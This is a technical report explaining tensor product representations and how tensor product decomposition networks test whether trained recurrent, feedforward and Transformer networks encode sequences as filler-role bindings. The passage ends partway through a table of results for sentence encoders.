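# Detecting implicit tensor product structure in trained neural networks

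## What a tensor product representation is and how to look for one in a trained network

A tensor product representation (TPR) stores a structured object, such as a list, a sentence or a formula, in a single array of numbers. The method assigns one set of numbers to each element of the structure and another to each position, multiplies each element's numbers by those of its position, and adds up the products. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) as a way for networks of simple connected units to hold symbolic structures. Standard neural networks are not built to use TPRs, but since 2018 a small, overlapping group of researchers has been testing whether they learn to do so during ordinary training. Most of the tests fit a TPR to the numbers inside a network, then check whether the network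 can still perform its task when the TPR replaces those numbers.

### What sits between input and output

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training runs the program on examples and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters until the outputs match the desired ones. Between input and output, the network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers such as (2.0, −0.3), and nobody chooses what these numbers stand for.

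In a task from McCoy's talk *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (2025), a network receives numerals such as 16 5 40 and has to write them out as words in reverse order, here "forty five sixteen". An encoder turns the numerals into a vector, and a decoder turns that vector into words. In the simplest designs the decoder has no other access to the input, so if the network answers correctly on inputs that were absent from its training, the vector must carry both which numbers occurred and where each one stood. We still don't know how the vector arranges that information, and reading it by eye doesn't help, since in the earliest of the experiments that follow it was just a row of 60 unlabeled decimals.

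### Why a sum of word vectors loses the order

Suppose a network has a vector for every word. The simplest way to get a vector for a sentence is to add up its word vectors. In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), *dogs* is (2.0, −0.3) and *jump* is (0.6, 1.8), so *dogs jump* is (2.6, 1.5). But the sum is the same in any order, so *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* get the same vector, as do 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. Cognitive scientists call the general problem of how a system ties a piece of content to its place the binding problem.

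One way to restore the order is to give every combination of word and position its own vector, so that *cats*-as-subject and *cats*-as-object are two unrelated items. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that the number of vectors becomes unmanageable for natural language and that the scheme leaves out how the items relate to one another. With 10,000 words and ten positions, the network would need 100,000 vectors, and nothing would connect the ten for *cats*. A TPR needs only 10,010 vectors, one for each word and one for each position, and computes the combinations from them.

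### Fillers, roles and their product

An element of a structure is a filler, and the position it occupies is a role. In *cats chase dogs* the fillers are the three words and the roles might be subject, verb and object. In the list 2, 1, 7 the fillers are the numbers and the roles might be first, second and third. Every filler has a vector *f* and every role has a vector *r*. To bind a filler to a role, one takes their tensor product, written *f* ⊗ *r*: a table with one row for each number in *f* and one column for each number in *r*, in which every cell holds the product of its row's number and its column's number. The TPR of the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

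$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Take an alphabet of two letters, with vectors *f*_A = (2, 0) and *f*_B = (1, 3), and two positions, with vectors *r*₁ = (1, 0) and *r*₂ = (1, 1). The string AB binds A to the first position and B to the second:

$$f_A \otimes r_1 + f_B \otimes r_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

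The string BA swaps the bindings:

$$f_B \otimes r_1 + f_A \otimes r_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The letters are the same and the matrices differ, so the order has survived.

It is also possible to get the letters back out, by an operation called unbinding. For each role one needs an unbinding vector *u* whose dot product (multiply matching entries, then add) is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. Here *u*₁ = (1, −1) does this for the first position, since its dot product with (1, 0) is 1 and with (1, 1) is 0. For the second position *u*₂ = (0, 1) works. Now take the dot product of each row of the AB matrix with *u*₁. The rows (3, 1) and (3, 3) give 2 and 0, which is *f*_A. With *u*₂ they give 1 and 3, which is *f*_B. On the BA matrix the same *u*₁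 gives (1, 3), so the first letter there is B. In general,

$$T u_j = \sum_i f_i \,(r_i \cdot u_j) = f_j$$

because every term but the *j*-th vanishes. The unbinding vector for a position is the same whatever the string, so a decoder that has to produce the first letter needs only one fixed linear operation.

Suitable unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. At most two role vectors with two entries each can be independent, so adding a third position to the example would require vectors with at least three entries. This condition applies to exact recovery, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues cite 2020 work by Haley and Smolensky in which unbinding stayed highly accurate without it.

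The choice of role vectors decides how visible the structure is. If *r*₂ were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the matrix for AB would have *f*_A as its first column and *f*_B as its second. The TPR would then be nothing more than a row of slots with one letter in each, a special case that Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, point out. With (1, 1) the first column mixes both letters, although no information has gone missing. If instead both positions share a single role vector, say (1, 0), then AB and BA both become

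$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and no operation can tell them apart. That is the plain sum of word vectors again, with a column of zeros attached. Researchers use this case as their control, under the name bag-of-words.

### From a design to a hypothesis about learning

Smolensky's paper was about how a network could hold symbolic structure. It did not address how to learn such representations from data, as the review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes. In a passage that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues quote, he judged the learning methods of his day too weak for networks to acquire linguistic representations, and added that if this ever changed "we will still need to *explain* how the representation is done". He expected the explanation to require the kind of analysis he had begun. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues read the passage as raising the possibility that networks might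 learn TPRs on their own. Smolensky's wording is a little more cautious, since it concerns the tools an explanation would need, but it comes close to that hypothesis, which is interesting because of an old dispute over whether neural networks replace symbols or implement them.

In 2012, Monner and Reggia analyzed a simplified LSTM (long short-term memory network, which processes its input one element at a time) to show how it builds role-filler representations. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues know of no earlier empirical search for learned role-filler structure. Monner and Reggia's analysis depended on the details of that one design, so it was hard to apply to other networks or to more complicated roles.

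*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) removed that restriction. Its tensor product decomposition network (TPDN) needs only the vectors that a trained network produces. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) calls the same model the Tensor Product Encoder, and uses DISCOVER (short for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations") for the task of finding an explicitly compositional approximation to a network's vectors. By 2026 McCoy, Soulos and colleagues were using DISCOVER for the method as a whole. This report uses the oldest name, TPDN, from here on.

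### Fitting the copy and testing it

The procedure goes as follows.

1. Take a trained network, the target network, and freeze its parameters. Run many inputs through it and record the vector *E* that its encoder produces for each one.
2. Posit the fillers and a role scheme, that is, a rule that assigns a role to every filler in an input. For a string of digits the fillers are normally just the digits. The role scheme is the real hypothesis.
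3. Give every filler and every role a vector with adjustable entries. For each input, build the TPR from these vectors, flatten the resulting matrix into one long vector by writing its rows end to end (the AB matrix above becomes (3, 1, 3, 3)), and multiply by an adjustable matrix *M*, which brings the result to the same length as *E*.
4. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors and *M* so as to make the squared error between the results and the recorded vectors as small as possible, on average over the inputs:

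$$\min_{f,\,r,\,M}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big\| \, M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i f_i^{(n)} \otimes r_i^{(n)}\Big) - E^{(n)} \Big\|^2$$

5. Take away the target network's encoder, put the fitted TPDN in its place, and feed the TPDN's vectors to the target's own decoder. Train nothing further. The share of inputs on which the decoder still produces the right output is the substitution accuracy.

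In their digit experiments, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues used filler and role vectors of length 20, so the flattened product had 400 entries. The target vector had 60 entries, so the matrix *M* that mapped the product to it had 24,000. Later versions add a constant vector *b* after the multiplication. Researchers therefore fit a TPR followed by a linear map, called a linearly-transformed TPR.

Smolensky's original scheme had no such map. The map lets the flattened tensor product match the size of the target vector. Without it, a target with 127 entries would require filler or role vectors with only one entry, because 127 is prime. More importantly, a network may store the right arrangement in a transformed form. Suppose a network codes A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3 and stores the pair CA as the vector (3, 1), which is easy to read. If the plane containing these points is rotated, stretched and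 shifted, the individual numbers stop making sense, but the points keep their systematic arrangement, and later layers can easily undo the change. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues compare the map to the constant that relates heights in metres to heights in feet. However, the map also makes up for the difference between the tensor product and several other ways of binding, so a good fit does not show which of them the network uses.

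McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tried fitting with and without the map on a network that reverses strings of up to six digits, using twelve combinations of filler and role length. Substitution accuracy never rose above 0.001 without the map, but reached 0.99 with it in the best combination, which had role vectors of length six. Accuracy fell to 0.67 at role length five, 0.37 at four and 0.14 at three, even though the filler vectors grew longer. The strings have up to six positions, and six role vectors can be linearly independent only if each has at least six entries. Exact unbinding requires this independence, which is probably why the shorter role vectors fit worse.

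Squared error alone is a poor test of the hypothesis because its size is hard to interpret and doesn't show whether the decoder depends on the features that the TPDN gets wrong. Zhang and McCoy report both kinds of measure for six networks, covering three recurrent designs (which process a sequence one element at a time) and two tasks, copying and reversing sequences of six numbers. The TPDNs captured about 94% of the variation in the target vectors (an average R² of 0.9385), but the average substitution accuracy was 99.97%, so the decoders hardly needed the remaining 6%. The substitution test is also strict, because the decoder keeps the parameters it learned with the original encoder and can't adapt to the substitute. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues call substitution accuracy "approximation accuracy" and count an output as correct only if the entire sequence is right.

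A high score means that a short formula can replace the encoder, including all its nonlinear steps, with little effect on the decoder's output. It does not mean that the encoder multiplies filler vectors by role vectors, because the fit describes the encoder's output vectors, not how the network computes them.

### The role schemes

Everything in the fit depends on step 2. The 2016 paper *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* distinguishes two broad types of role: positional roles, such as "the third symbol from the left", and contextual roles, such as "the symbol between *x* and *y*". The experiments draw on both. In a two-page summary of the method, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2020), *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, apply six schemes to the string 5239, counting positions from zero:

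| Role scheme | What the role records | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | distance from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Right-to-left | distance from the end | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidirectional | both distances | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Wickelroles | the neighbour on each side | (#, 2) | (5, 3) | (2, 9) | (3, #) |
| Tree | the path from the top of a tree | L | RLL | RLR | RR |
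| Bag-of-words | nothing | *r*₀ | *r*₀ | *r*₀ | *r*₀ |

The sign # marks the edge of the string. Wickelroles are named after Wickelgren, who proposed this context-based coding in 1969. Rumelhart and McClelland used it in a well-known 1986 network that learned English past tenses. The bidirectional scheme also has a precedent in psychology. Fischer-Baum and colleagues found in 2010 that people encode letter positions from both ends of the word when spelling.

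The tree scheme needs a tree, but a string of digits has none of its own. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues build one by repeatedly joining the smallest digit, excluding the last, to its right-hand neighbour, which then stands for the pair. For 5239, this joins 2 to 3, then that pair to 9, then 5 to the rest. The path from the root to 2 goes right, left, left, so the role of 2 is RLL. Its neighbour 5 has the role L, so digits that are adjacent in the string can be far apart in the tree.

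The schemes use very different numbers of roles. For lists of up to six letters from the 26-letter alphabet, the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes each have six roles, the bidirectional scheme has 21, and the Wickelrole scheme has 729. With a vocabulary of English words, the number of Wickelroles would be roughly the square of the vocabulary size, so McCoy, Linzen and colleagues dropped them when they moved on to sentences.

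### Why a TPDN can fail

A flexible enough model fits anything, and then its success says little. The defence against this worry is that a TPR with a fixed role scheme is a rigid object. Under left-to-right roles, to use an example from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, any TPR has to obey

$$\mathrm{TPR}(QMZ) - \mathrm{TPR}(QS) + \mathrm{TPR}(VS) = \mathrm{TPR}(VMZ)$$

Writing out the bindings shows why. QMZ is Q-first plus M-second plus Z-third. Subtracting QS removes Q-first and S-second, and adding VS adds V-first and puts S-second back. The result is V-first plus M-second plus Z-third, which is VMZ. The equality still holds after the linear map, because the map acts on each binding separately, and after cancellation the constant *b* appears once on each side.

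The two-letter example follows the same pattern. The strings AB, AA and BA leave no freedom over BB:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 6 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the matrix on the right is indeed *f*_B ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*_B ⊗ *r*₂.

A trained network need not satisfy such identities. It could give every string an arbitrary vector of its own, and a decoder with enough capacity could still turn each one into the right output. The vectors would contain all the information, but no left-to-right TPDN would fit them. A left-to-right TPDN has only 60 fixed vectors, one for each digit in each position, and it must represent each of the 1,111,110 digit strings of length one to six by adding up at most six of these vectors.

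A different role scheme imposes different identities. Under right-to-left roles, the two sides of the QMZ equation differ by (*f*_Q − *f*_V) ⊗ (*r*_third-to-last − *r*_second-to-last), which is zero only if Q and V have the same vector or the two positions do. Otherwise the equation fails unless *M* maps that difference to zero. Bidirectional roles impose fewer constraints than either one-way scheme. Q has different roles in QMZ and QS because the strings differ in length, so the identity is guaranteed only for strings of equal length, as in QMZ − QST + VST = VMZ. Even so, 21 roles and ten digits give 210 vectors to represent more than a million strings.

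These identities have the same form as the word-vector analogy in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, and one can check them on a network's own vectors without fitting anything. Zhang and McCoy ran this check on their copying and reversing networks. They combined the vectors for three sequences, for example 2 1 7 minus 3 1 0 plus 3 5 0, and ranked all candidate sequences by how closely their vectors matched the result in direction. The predicted sequence, 2 5 7 in this example, ranked first 99.2% of the time.

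TPDNs also sometimes fit poorly on networks that have mastered their task. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues fitted two TPDNs of the same kind, with the same number of adjustable parameters, to the digit-reversing network. The one with right-to-left roles scored 0.99, and the one with left-to-right roles scored 0.06.

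## Small networks trained to copy, reverse and sort lists

The digit-reversing network is one of 180 small networks that McCoy, Linzen and colleagues used to introduce the TPDN at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. They used strings of digits because the digits have no meaning. A network trained on sentences can sometimes do its task from the words alone, ignoring their order, but this shortcut doesn't work on random strings.

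### Copying with three kinds of recurrent network

In the copying task, a network must return its input string unchanged. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues generated 50,000 different strings of one to six digits, averaging 5.2 digits. They used 40,000 for training, 5,000 for deciding when to stop training and 5,000 for testing. The training strings are less than 4% of those possible, so a network that does well on the test strings must have done more than memorize the training strings.

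Every network consists of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common recurrent design that updates a vector, the hidden state, after each element. The researchers arranged them in three ways. In the unidirectional network, the encoder reads the string from left to right, and its last hidden state, 60 numbers long, becomes the vector *E* that the TPDN has to imitate. The bidirectional network has two encoders, one starting from each end, which supply 30 numbers each. Its decoder also runs in both directions and predicts each digit from both hidden states. The tree-based network receives the digits and the same tree that the tree role scheme uses. Its encoder combines the digits up the tree into one vector at the root, and its decoder works back down to the leaves.

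All the decoders compute each hidden state from the previous one (or, in a tree, from the parent node's), without receiving the digits they have already produced. The researchers gave them the output length or, for trees, the positions of the leaves.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues predicted that each network's roles would match its architecture, with left-to-right roles in the unidirectional network, bidirectional roles in the bidirectional one and tree roles in the tree-based one. They trained five copies of each network from different random starting parameters, fitted a TPDN with each of the six role schemes to every copy, and averaged the results.

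The tree-based networks matched the prediction. They copied 98.9% of the test strings correctly, and a TPDN with tree roles reached a substitution accuracy of 0.96. No other role scheme scored above 0.10.

The unidirectional networks copied 99.9% of the test strings. Bidirectional roles fitted them best, scoring more than 0.99, compared with 0.87 for left-to-right roles and 0.11 for right-to-left roles. A bidirectional TPDN becomes a left-to-right one if it gives the same vector to every role with the same left-hand distance, such as (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3). Merging the roles this way removes the distance from the end and lowers the score by about 12 percentage points, whereas merging those with the same right-hand distance lowers it by 88. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues therefore call the network's roles "mildly bidirectional". They don't explain why the distance from the end matters,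 but one plausible reason is that a GRU revises its whole hidden state at every step, so the trace a digit leaves may depend on how many digits came after it.

### The network that no role scheme fitted

None of the six role schemes fit the bidirectional networks. The schemes scored between 0.006 and 0.18, and the highest score came from the bidirectional roles, which the researchers had expected to find. These networks were also the worst at the task, copying only 83% of the test strings.

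McCoy, Linzen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The network may use a role scheme they did not try, it may encode the order of the digits by some method other than a TPR, or it may never have learned a robust method, which would also explain its mediocre copying. They suggest that the vector may be too small when the two directions have to share its 60 numbers.

Their appendix helps to choose between these explanations, because it includes networks whose encoder and decoder have different designs. A bidirectional encoder with a unidirectional decoder copied 99.3% of the test strings, and bidirectional roles fitted it at 0.92, so splitting the encoder's vector into two halves of 30 numbers does no great harm. A unidirectional encoder with a bidirectional decoder copied 94.9% of the strings, yet no scheme fitted it better than 0.40. This second network probably has a robust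 method, since it never saw the test strings in training. An untried role scheme or a different kind of code seems a more likely reason for its poor fit. The bidirectional decoder also compresses the vector the most, because a linear layer reduces its 60 numbers to 30 before the two directions start to write.

### What the decoder contributes

The researchers paired each of the three encoders with each of the three decoders. The table gives each network's own accuracy on copying, followed by the substitution accuracy under each role scheme. It leaves out bag-of-words, which never scored above 0.009.

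| Decoder | Encoder | Network's own accuracy | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional | Unidirectional | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.112 | 0.992 | 0.279 | 0.246 |
| Unidirectional | Bidirectional | 0.993 | 0.748 | 0.136 | 0.921 | 0.209 | 0.207 |
| Unidirectional | Tree | 0.981 | 0.708 | 0.330 | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.529 |
| Bidirectional | Unidirectional | 0.949 | 0.275 | 0.273 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.238 |
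| Bidirectional | Bidirectional | 0.834 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| Bidirectional | Tree | 0.891 | 0.359 | 0.375 | 0.491 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Tree | Unidirectional | 0.979 | 0.053 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| Tree | Bidirectional | 0.967 | 0.051 | 0.081 | 0.088 | 0.095 | 0.835 |
| Tree | Tree | 0.989 | 0.041 | 0.069 | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.958 |

The rows fall into three groups according to the decoder. With a unidirectional decoder, bidirectional roles fit best and left-to-right roles come second, whatever the encoder. With a tree decoder, only tree roles fit well. The encoder has a smaller effect. For example, with a unidirectional decoder, replacing a unidirectional encoder with a tree encoder raises the score of tree roles from 0.25 to 0.53, but bidirectional roles still score much higher.

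When a unidirectional encoder is paired with a tree decoder, a TPDN with tree roles fits the encoder's vectors at 0.88, while one with left-to-right roles fits them at 0.05. This is the most striking combination because the encoder reads plain digits from left to right and is not given the tree. A digit's position in the tree depends on the values of the digits around it, including later ones.

This is probably because the encoder's parameters change only in response to errors in the decoder's output, so the encoder learns an arrangement that its decoder can use. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues conclude from this that people who design new networks, who usually concentrate on the encoder, may get further by working on the decoder if they want a particular kind of representation.

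### What the task contributes

They also trained the same nine combinations on reversing, sorting and interleaving. Interleaving takes digits alternately from the left and right ends of the string, so that 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. These are the substitution accuracies for networks with a unidirectional encoder and decoder on the three tasks that depend on order:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag-of-words |
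|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same design, so the differences come from the task. Copying favours the distance from the start of the list, reversing favours the distance from the end, and interleaving needs both.

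A simple account covers all three rows. A unidirectional decoder writes one digit after another, so it helps if the vector encodes each digit by its position in the output. In copying, that position is the distance from the start of the input, and in reversing it is the distance from the end. In interleaving it depends on both. Counting from zero, a digit at distance *i* from the start and *j* from the end comes out at position 2*i* if *i* ≤ *j*, and otherwise at position 2*j* + 1. The 1 in the example has *i* = 4 and *j* = 1, so it comes out at position 3, which is the fourth place in the output. The distance from the start is not enough by itself, because the second digit comes out second in a two-digit string but third in a six-digit string.

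This is an interpretation of the numbers, and McCoy, Linzen and colleagues don't commit to it. It can't fully explain copying, where left-to-right roles score 12 points lower than bidirectional ones, but it suggests caution about interleaving. A scheme that used only the output position would have six roles, and since the two distances together determine that position, a bidirectional TPDN could imitate it perfectly. The score of 0.99 therefore shows that the pair of distances is sufficient, but not that the network treats all 21 pairs as different. Neither this experiment nor its 2026 successor fitted the six-role version.

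Networks with tree decoders reversed and interleaved between 91% and 97% of their test strings correctly, but tree roles fitted them at only 0.37 to 0.61, and every other role scheme did worse. These networks may represent each digit by its position in a tree over the output, which the researchers did not test. Bidirectional roles fitted networks with bidirectional decoders much better on interleaving (0.60 to 0.73) than on copying (0.18 to 0.49), so a bidirectional decoder does not rule out a partial fit.

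Three order-dependent tasks and nine network designs make 27 combinations. The best of the six role schemes scores above 0.9 in eight of them and below 0.5 in another eight. The claim in the paper's title, that recurrent networks implicitly implement TPRs, fits the first eight much better than the second eight. Seven of the first eight have a unidirectional decoder, and the other is the copying network with a tree encoder and a tree decoder.

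### Other ways to bind a filler to a role

A low score can also come from the fitting procedure. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tried replacing the tensor product in the TPDN with two operations that take less computation, testing them on the unidirectional network that reverses strings. The elementwise product multiplies each entry of the filler vector by the matching entry of the role vector. Circular convolution computes the same products as the tensor product but sums them in groups, so the result is only as long as one of the two vectors.

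With vectors of length 20 and right-to-left roles, the elementwise product scored 0.62 and circular convolution scored 0.05, compared with 0.99 for the tensor product. At length 60, the elementwise product matched the tensor product, scoring 0.99 with both right-to-left and bidirectional roles. It used 4,600 parameters at that length, while the tensor product needs 24,000 at length 20.

At length 60, circular convolution reached 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional roles. A bidirectional model can copy a right-to-left one exactly by giving the same vector to all roles with the same right-hand distance, so a good solution existed and training failed to find it. The tensor product did not have this problem, but the example shows that a poor fit can result from failed optimisation.

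### Letters, and networks that are not recurrent

The 2019 experiments covered only recurrent networks, but most current language models are Transformers. In 2026, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues repeated the experiments with four kinds of network and with letters instead of digits. Each list contains one to six capital letters, which may repeat. The tasks are copying, reversing and interleaving, which turns Q M Z V R into Q R M V Z. For each task, the researchers generated 57,000 input-output pairs and set aside 5,000 for testing.

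One of the four is the feedforward network, or multi-layer perceptron, which has no memory and passes its input through its layers once. It needs an input of fixed size, so padding symbols fill out short lists, and it produces all output positions together. Another is a unidirectional GRU with a hidden state of 64 numbers.

The third is a Transformer, whose encoder produces one vector for every letter of the input. It computes these vectors by attention, which lets each position collect information from the others, and its decoder can draw on all of them. This is a problem for the experiment because each vector probably has to carry only its own letter and that letter's position. Nothing forces the network to combine several letters in one vector, which is the case where binding is interesting.

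McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore devised the bottleneck Transformer, which is identical to the ordinary one except that its decoder can read only the vector at the first input position. That vector has to hold the entire list. It can do so because the encoder's attention runs in both directions, which lets the first position collect information from the letters to its right.

They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task, 120 in total, and all had near-perfect scores. They then fitted five TPDNs to each network, one for each role scheme (left-to-right, right-to-left, bidirectional, Wickelroles and bag-of-words), for a total of 600. For the ordinary Transformer, the TPDN has to reproduce every encoder vector, each as a single letter bound to a single role.

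Bidirectional roles fit closely in all twelve pairings. Average substitution accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of them and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck Transformer trained to reverse. The worst of the ten GRUs trained to reverse reached 0.9998. Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every pairing, despite having far more adjustable parameters, and bag-of-words did poorly throughout.

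The better one-way scheme again depends on the task. Left-to-right roles generally beat right-to-left roles on networks that copy, and the ranking flips on networks that reverse. Neither scheme works for most of the interleaving networks. McCoy's 2022 dissertation discusses the exceptions. These comparisons are more informative about what a network tracks than the bidirectional scores are, because a bidirectional TPDN has enough freedom to match whichever one-way scheme fits.

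Some of the twelve successes are more impressive than others. The feedforward network joins the vectors of its six input symbols end to end, which already gives a TPR of the simplest kind. The network then applies two linear layers and one ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to produce the vector that McCoy, Soulos and colleagues analysed. Linear layers preserve the TPR form, so only the ReLU could have spoiled the fit. The ordinary Transformer was also an easy case, since each of its vectors needs to encode just one letter and one role. The GRU and the bottleneck Transformer are harder tests, and a TPR fits their vectors too.

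The evidence for the GRU result is also stronger than in 2019. The newer GRU decoder produces one letter at a time, with access to the previous letters, and has to mark the end of the list itself, so the earlier fit did not depend on the unusual decoder used then. But the 2026 experiments included no bidirectional recurrent decoders or tree decoders, which produced almost all the poor fits in 2019. The nearly uniform success in 2026 is therefore partly due to the choice of networks, and what the bidirectional networks of 2019 were doing is still unknown.

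Another limit of these scores is that a TPDN can fit closely even if every combination of letter and position has its own unrelated vector. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues therefore also ran fits with some of these pairs withheld.

Constituent surgery on the networks that encode a list as one vector subtracts the fitted vector for one letter in its position and adds the vector for another letter in the same position. The decoders then produced the output for the edited list almost every time. For example, when the task was reversing and the edit changed W X C to W X D, the decoder produced D X W instead of C X W.

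### Sorting, where order does not matter

The bag-of-words scheme fails on every task so far except sorting. Sorting tests whether the scheme can succeed at all, since its failures on other tasks would mean little if it couldn't. To write out a list in ascending order, a network needs to know which elements the list contains and how often each occurs, but not their original positions.

In the 2019 experiment, the unidirectional networks sorted every test string correctly. A bag-of-words TPDN scored 0.89 on these networks, compared with about 0.001 on the copying networks. The other role schemes did about as well, ranging from 0.88 for Wickelroles to 0.92 for bidirectional roles. With a tree encoder and either a unidirectional or a bidirectional decoder, all six schemes scored at least 0.997. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues conclude that recurrent networks learn compositional representations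 only when the task requires them.

The sorting networks with tree decoders complicate that conclusion, although the paper does not discuss them. Bag-of-words reached only 0.25 to 0.28 on them, while tree roles reached 0.82 to 0.98. A tree decoder has to send each digit down the correct branch, so the decoder itself may require tree positions even when the task ignores input order.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues ran the same control with letters and their four kinds of network. They had to double the feedforward network's hidden layer from 64 to 128 numbers before it could learn to sort well. It then sorted 97.3% of the test lists correctly, and the other three networks sorted more than 99% correctly. The researchers added a sixth scheme, in which a letter's role is its place in alphabetical order. In Q M Z C, the roles are third, second, fourth and first. As before, the role is the letter's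 position in the output.

Bag-of-words now fitted all four kinds of network at least reasonably well, in contrast to the tasks that depend on order. But it was not the best scheme for any of them:

| Network | Best-fitting scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Alphabetical | 0.979 |
| GRU | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Transformer | Alphabetical | 0.871 |
| Bottleneck Transformer | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

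For most of the designs, bidirectional roles also beat bag-of-words. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues infer that the vectors still contain some information about the original order, even though the task doesn't require it. Substitution accuracy measures only what affects the decoder's output, so a good bag-of-words fit can't show that this information is absent.

They offer two explanations for the scores of 0.871 and 0.935, which are low compared with the other tasks. The networks may follow a TPR only roughly, or they may follow one exactly with a scheme that nobody has fitted. Such a scheme would have to combine a letter's alphabetical place, its position in the list and its neighbours, since adding any one of these to bag-of-words improves some of the fits. Repeated letters may also lower the scores, because a bag-of-words TPR assumes that a second M changes the vector exactly as the first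 did, and the sorting task doesn't require this.

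## Sentence encoders that a bag of words fits almost as well

In their 2019 paper, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues also fitted TPDNs to four networks that other researchers had trained on English sentences. Bag-of-words roles did nearly as well as roles that record position, even though a network that reads English, unlike one that sorts lists, would seem to need the order of its input. These networks date from 2013 to 2017, before large language models, and are now mostly of historical interest. They still matter for the method because the TPDNs fit them respectably but revealed little about their structure.

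### Four networks and their word vectors

Each network turns a sentence into a single vector.

| Encoder | Year | How it reads a sentence | What it learned to do | Vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford sentiment model | 2013 | up a tree | rate the sentiment of movie reviews | 25 |
| Skip-thought | 2015 | in one direction (LSTM) | predict the sentence before or after | 2,400 |
| SPINN | 2016 | up a tree | natural language inference | 300 |
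| InferSent | 2017 | in both directions (LSTM) | natural language inference | 4,096 |

In natural language inference, a network takes two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. SPINN and InferSent both learned this task from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI).

Unlike the digit-copying networks, none of the four sentence encoders was trained to reproduce its input, so nobody knew beforehand how much information about word order their encodings contained.

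The researchers fitted the TPDNs to the vectors that each network produced for the first sentence of each SNLI pair. They also tried text from WikiText-2, but the fits were worse, plausibly because the SNLI sentences are shorter and simpler.

The fillers are now words. With digits, the TPDN learned its ten filler vectors from scratch, but in preliminary experiments this worked poorly for words. The paper doesn't explain why; a likely reason is that many English words appear too rarely for the TPDN to learn good vectors for them. The researchers instead used each network's own word vectors, kept them fixed, and had the TPDN learn one linear map *A* to apply to all of them, along with the role vectors and the final matrix *M*.

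This makes the bag-of-words control stronger than it was for digits. If every word has the same role *r*₀, the TPDN reduces to a single matrix *B* applied to the sum of the word vectors *v*:

$$M\,\mathrm{flatten}\Big(\sum_i (A v_i) \otimes r_0\Big) = B \sum_i v_i$$

The vectors *v* come from earlier training on text, so their sum already holds a good deal about what a sentence is about.

### Squared error

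McCoy, Linzen and colleagues divided each TPDN's squared error by the error of a TPDN trained on random vectors to compare networks. A value of 0 means a perfect fit, and 1 means a fit no better than one to random vectors.

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Right-to-left | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
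| Bidirectional | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Tree | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Bag-of-words | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

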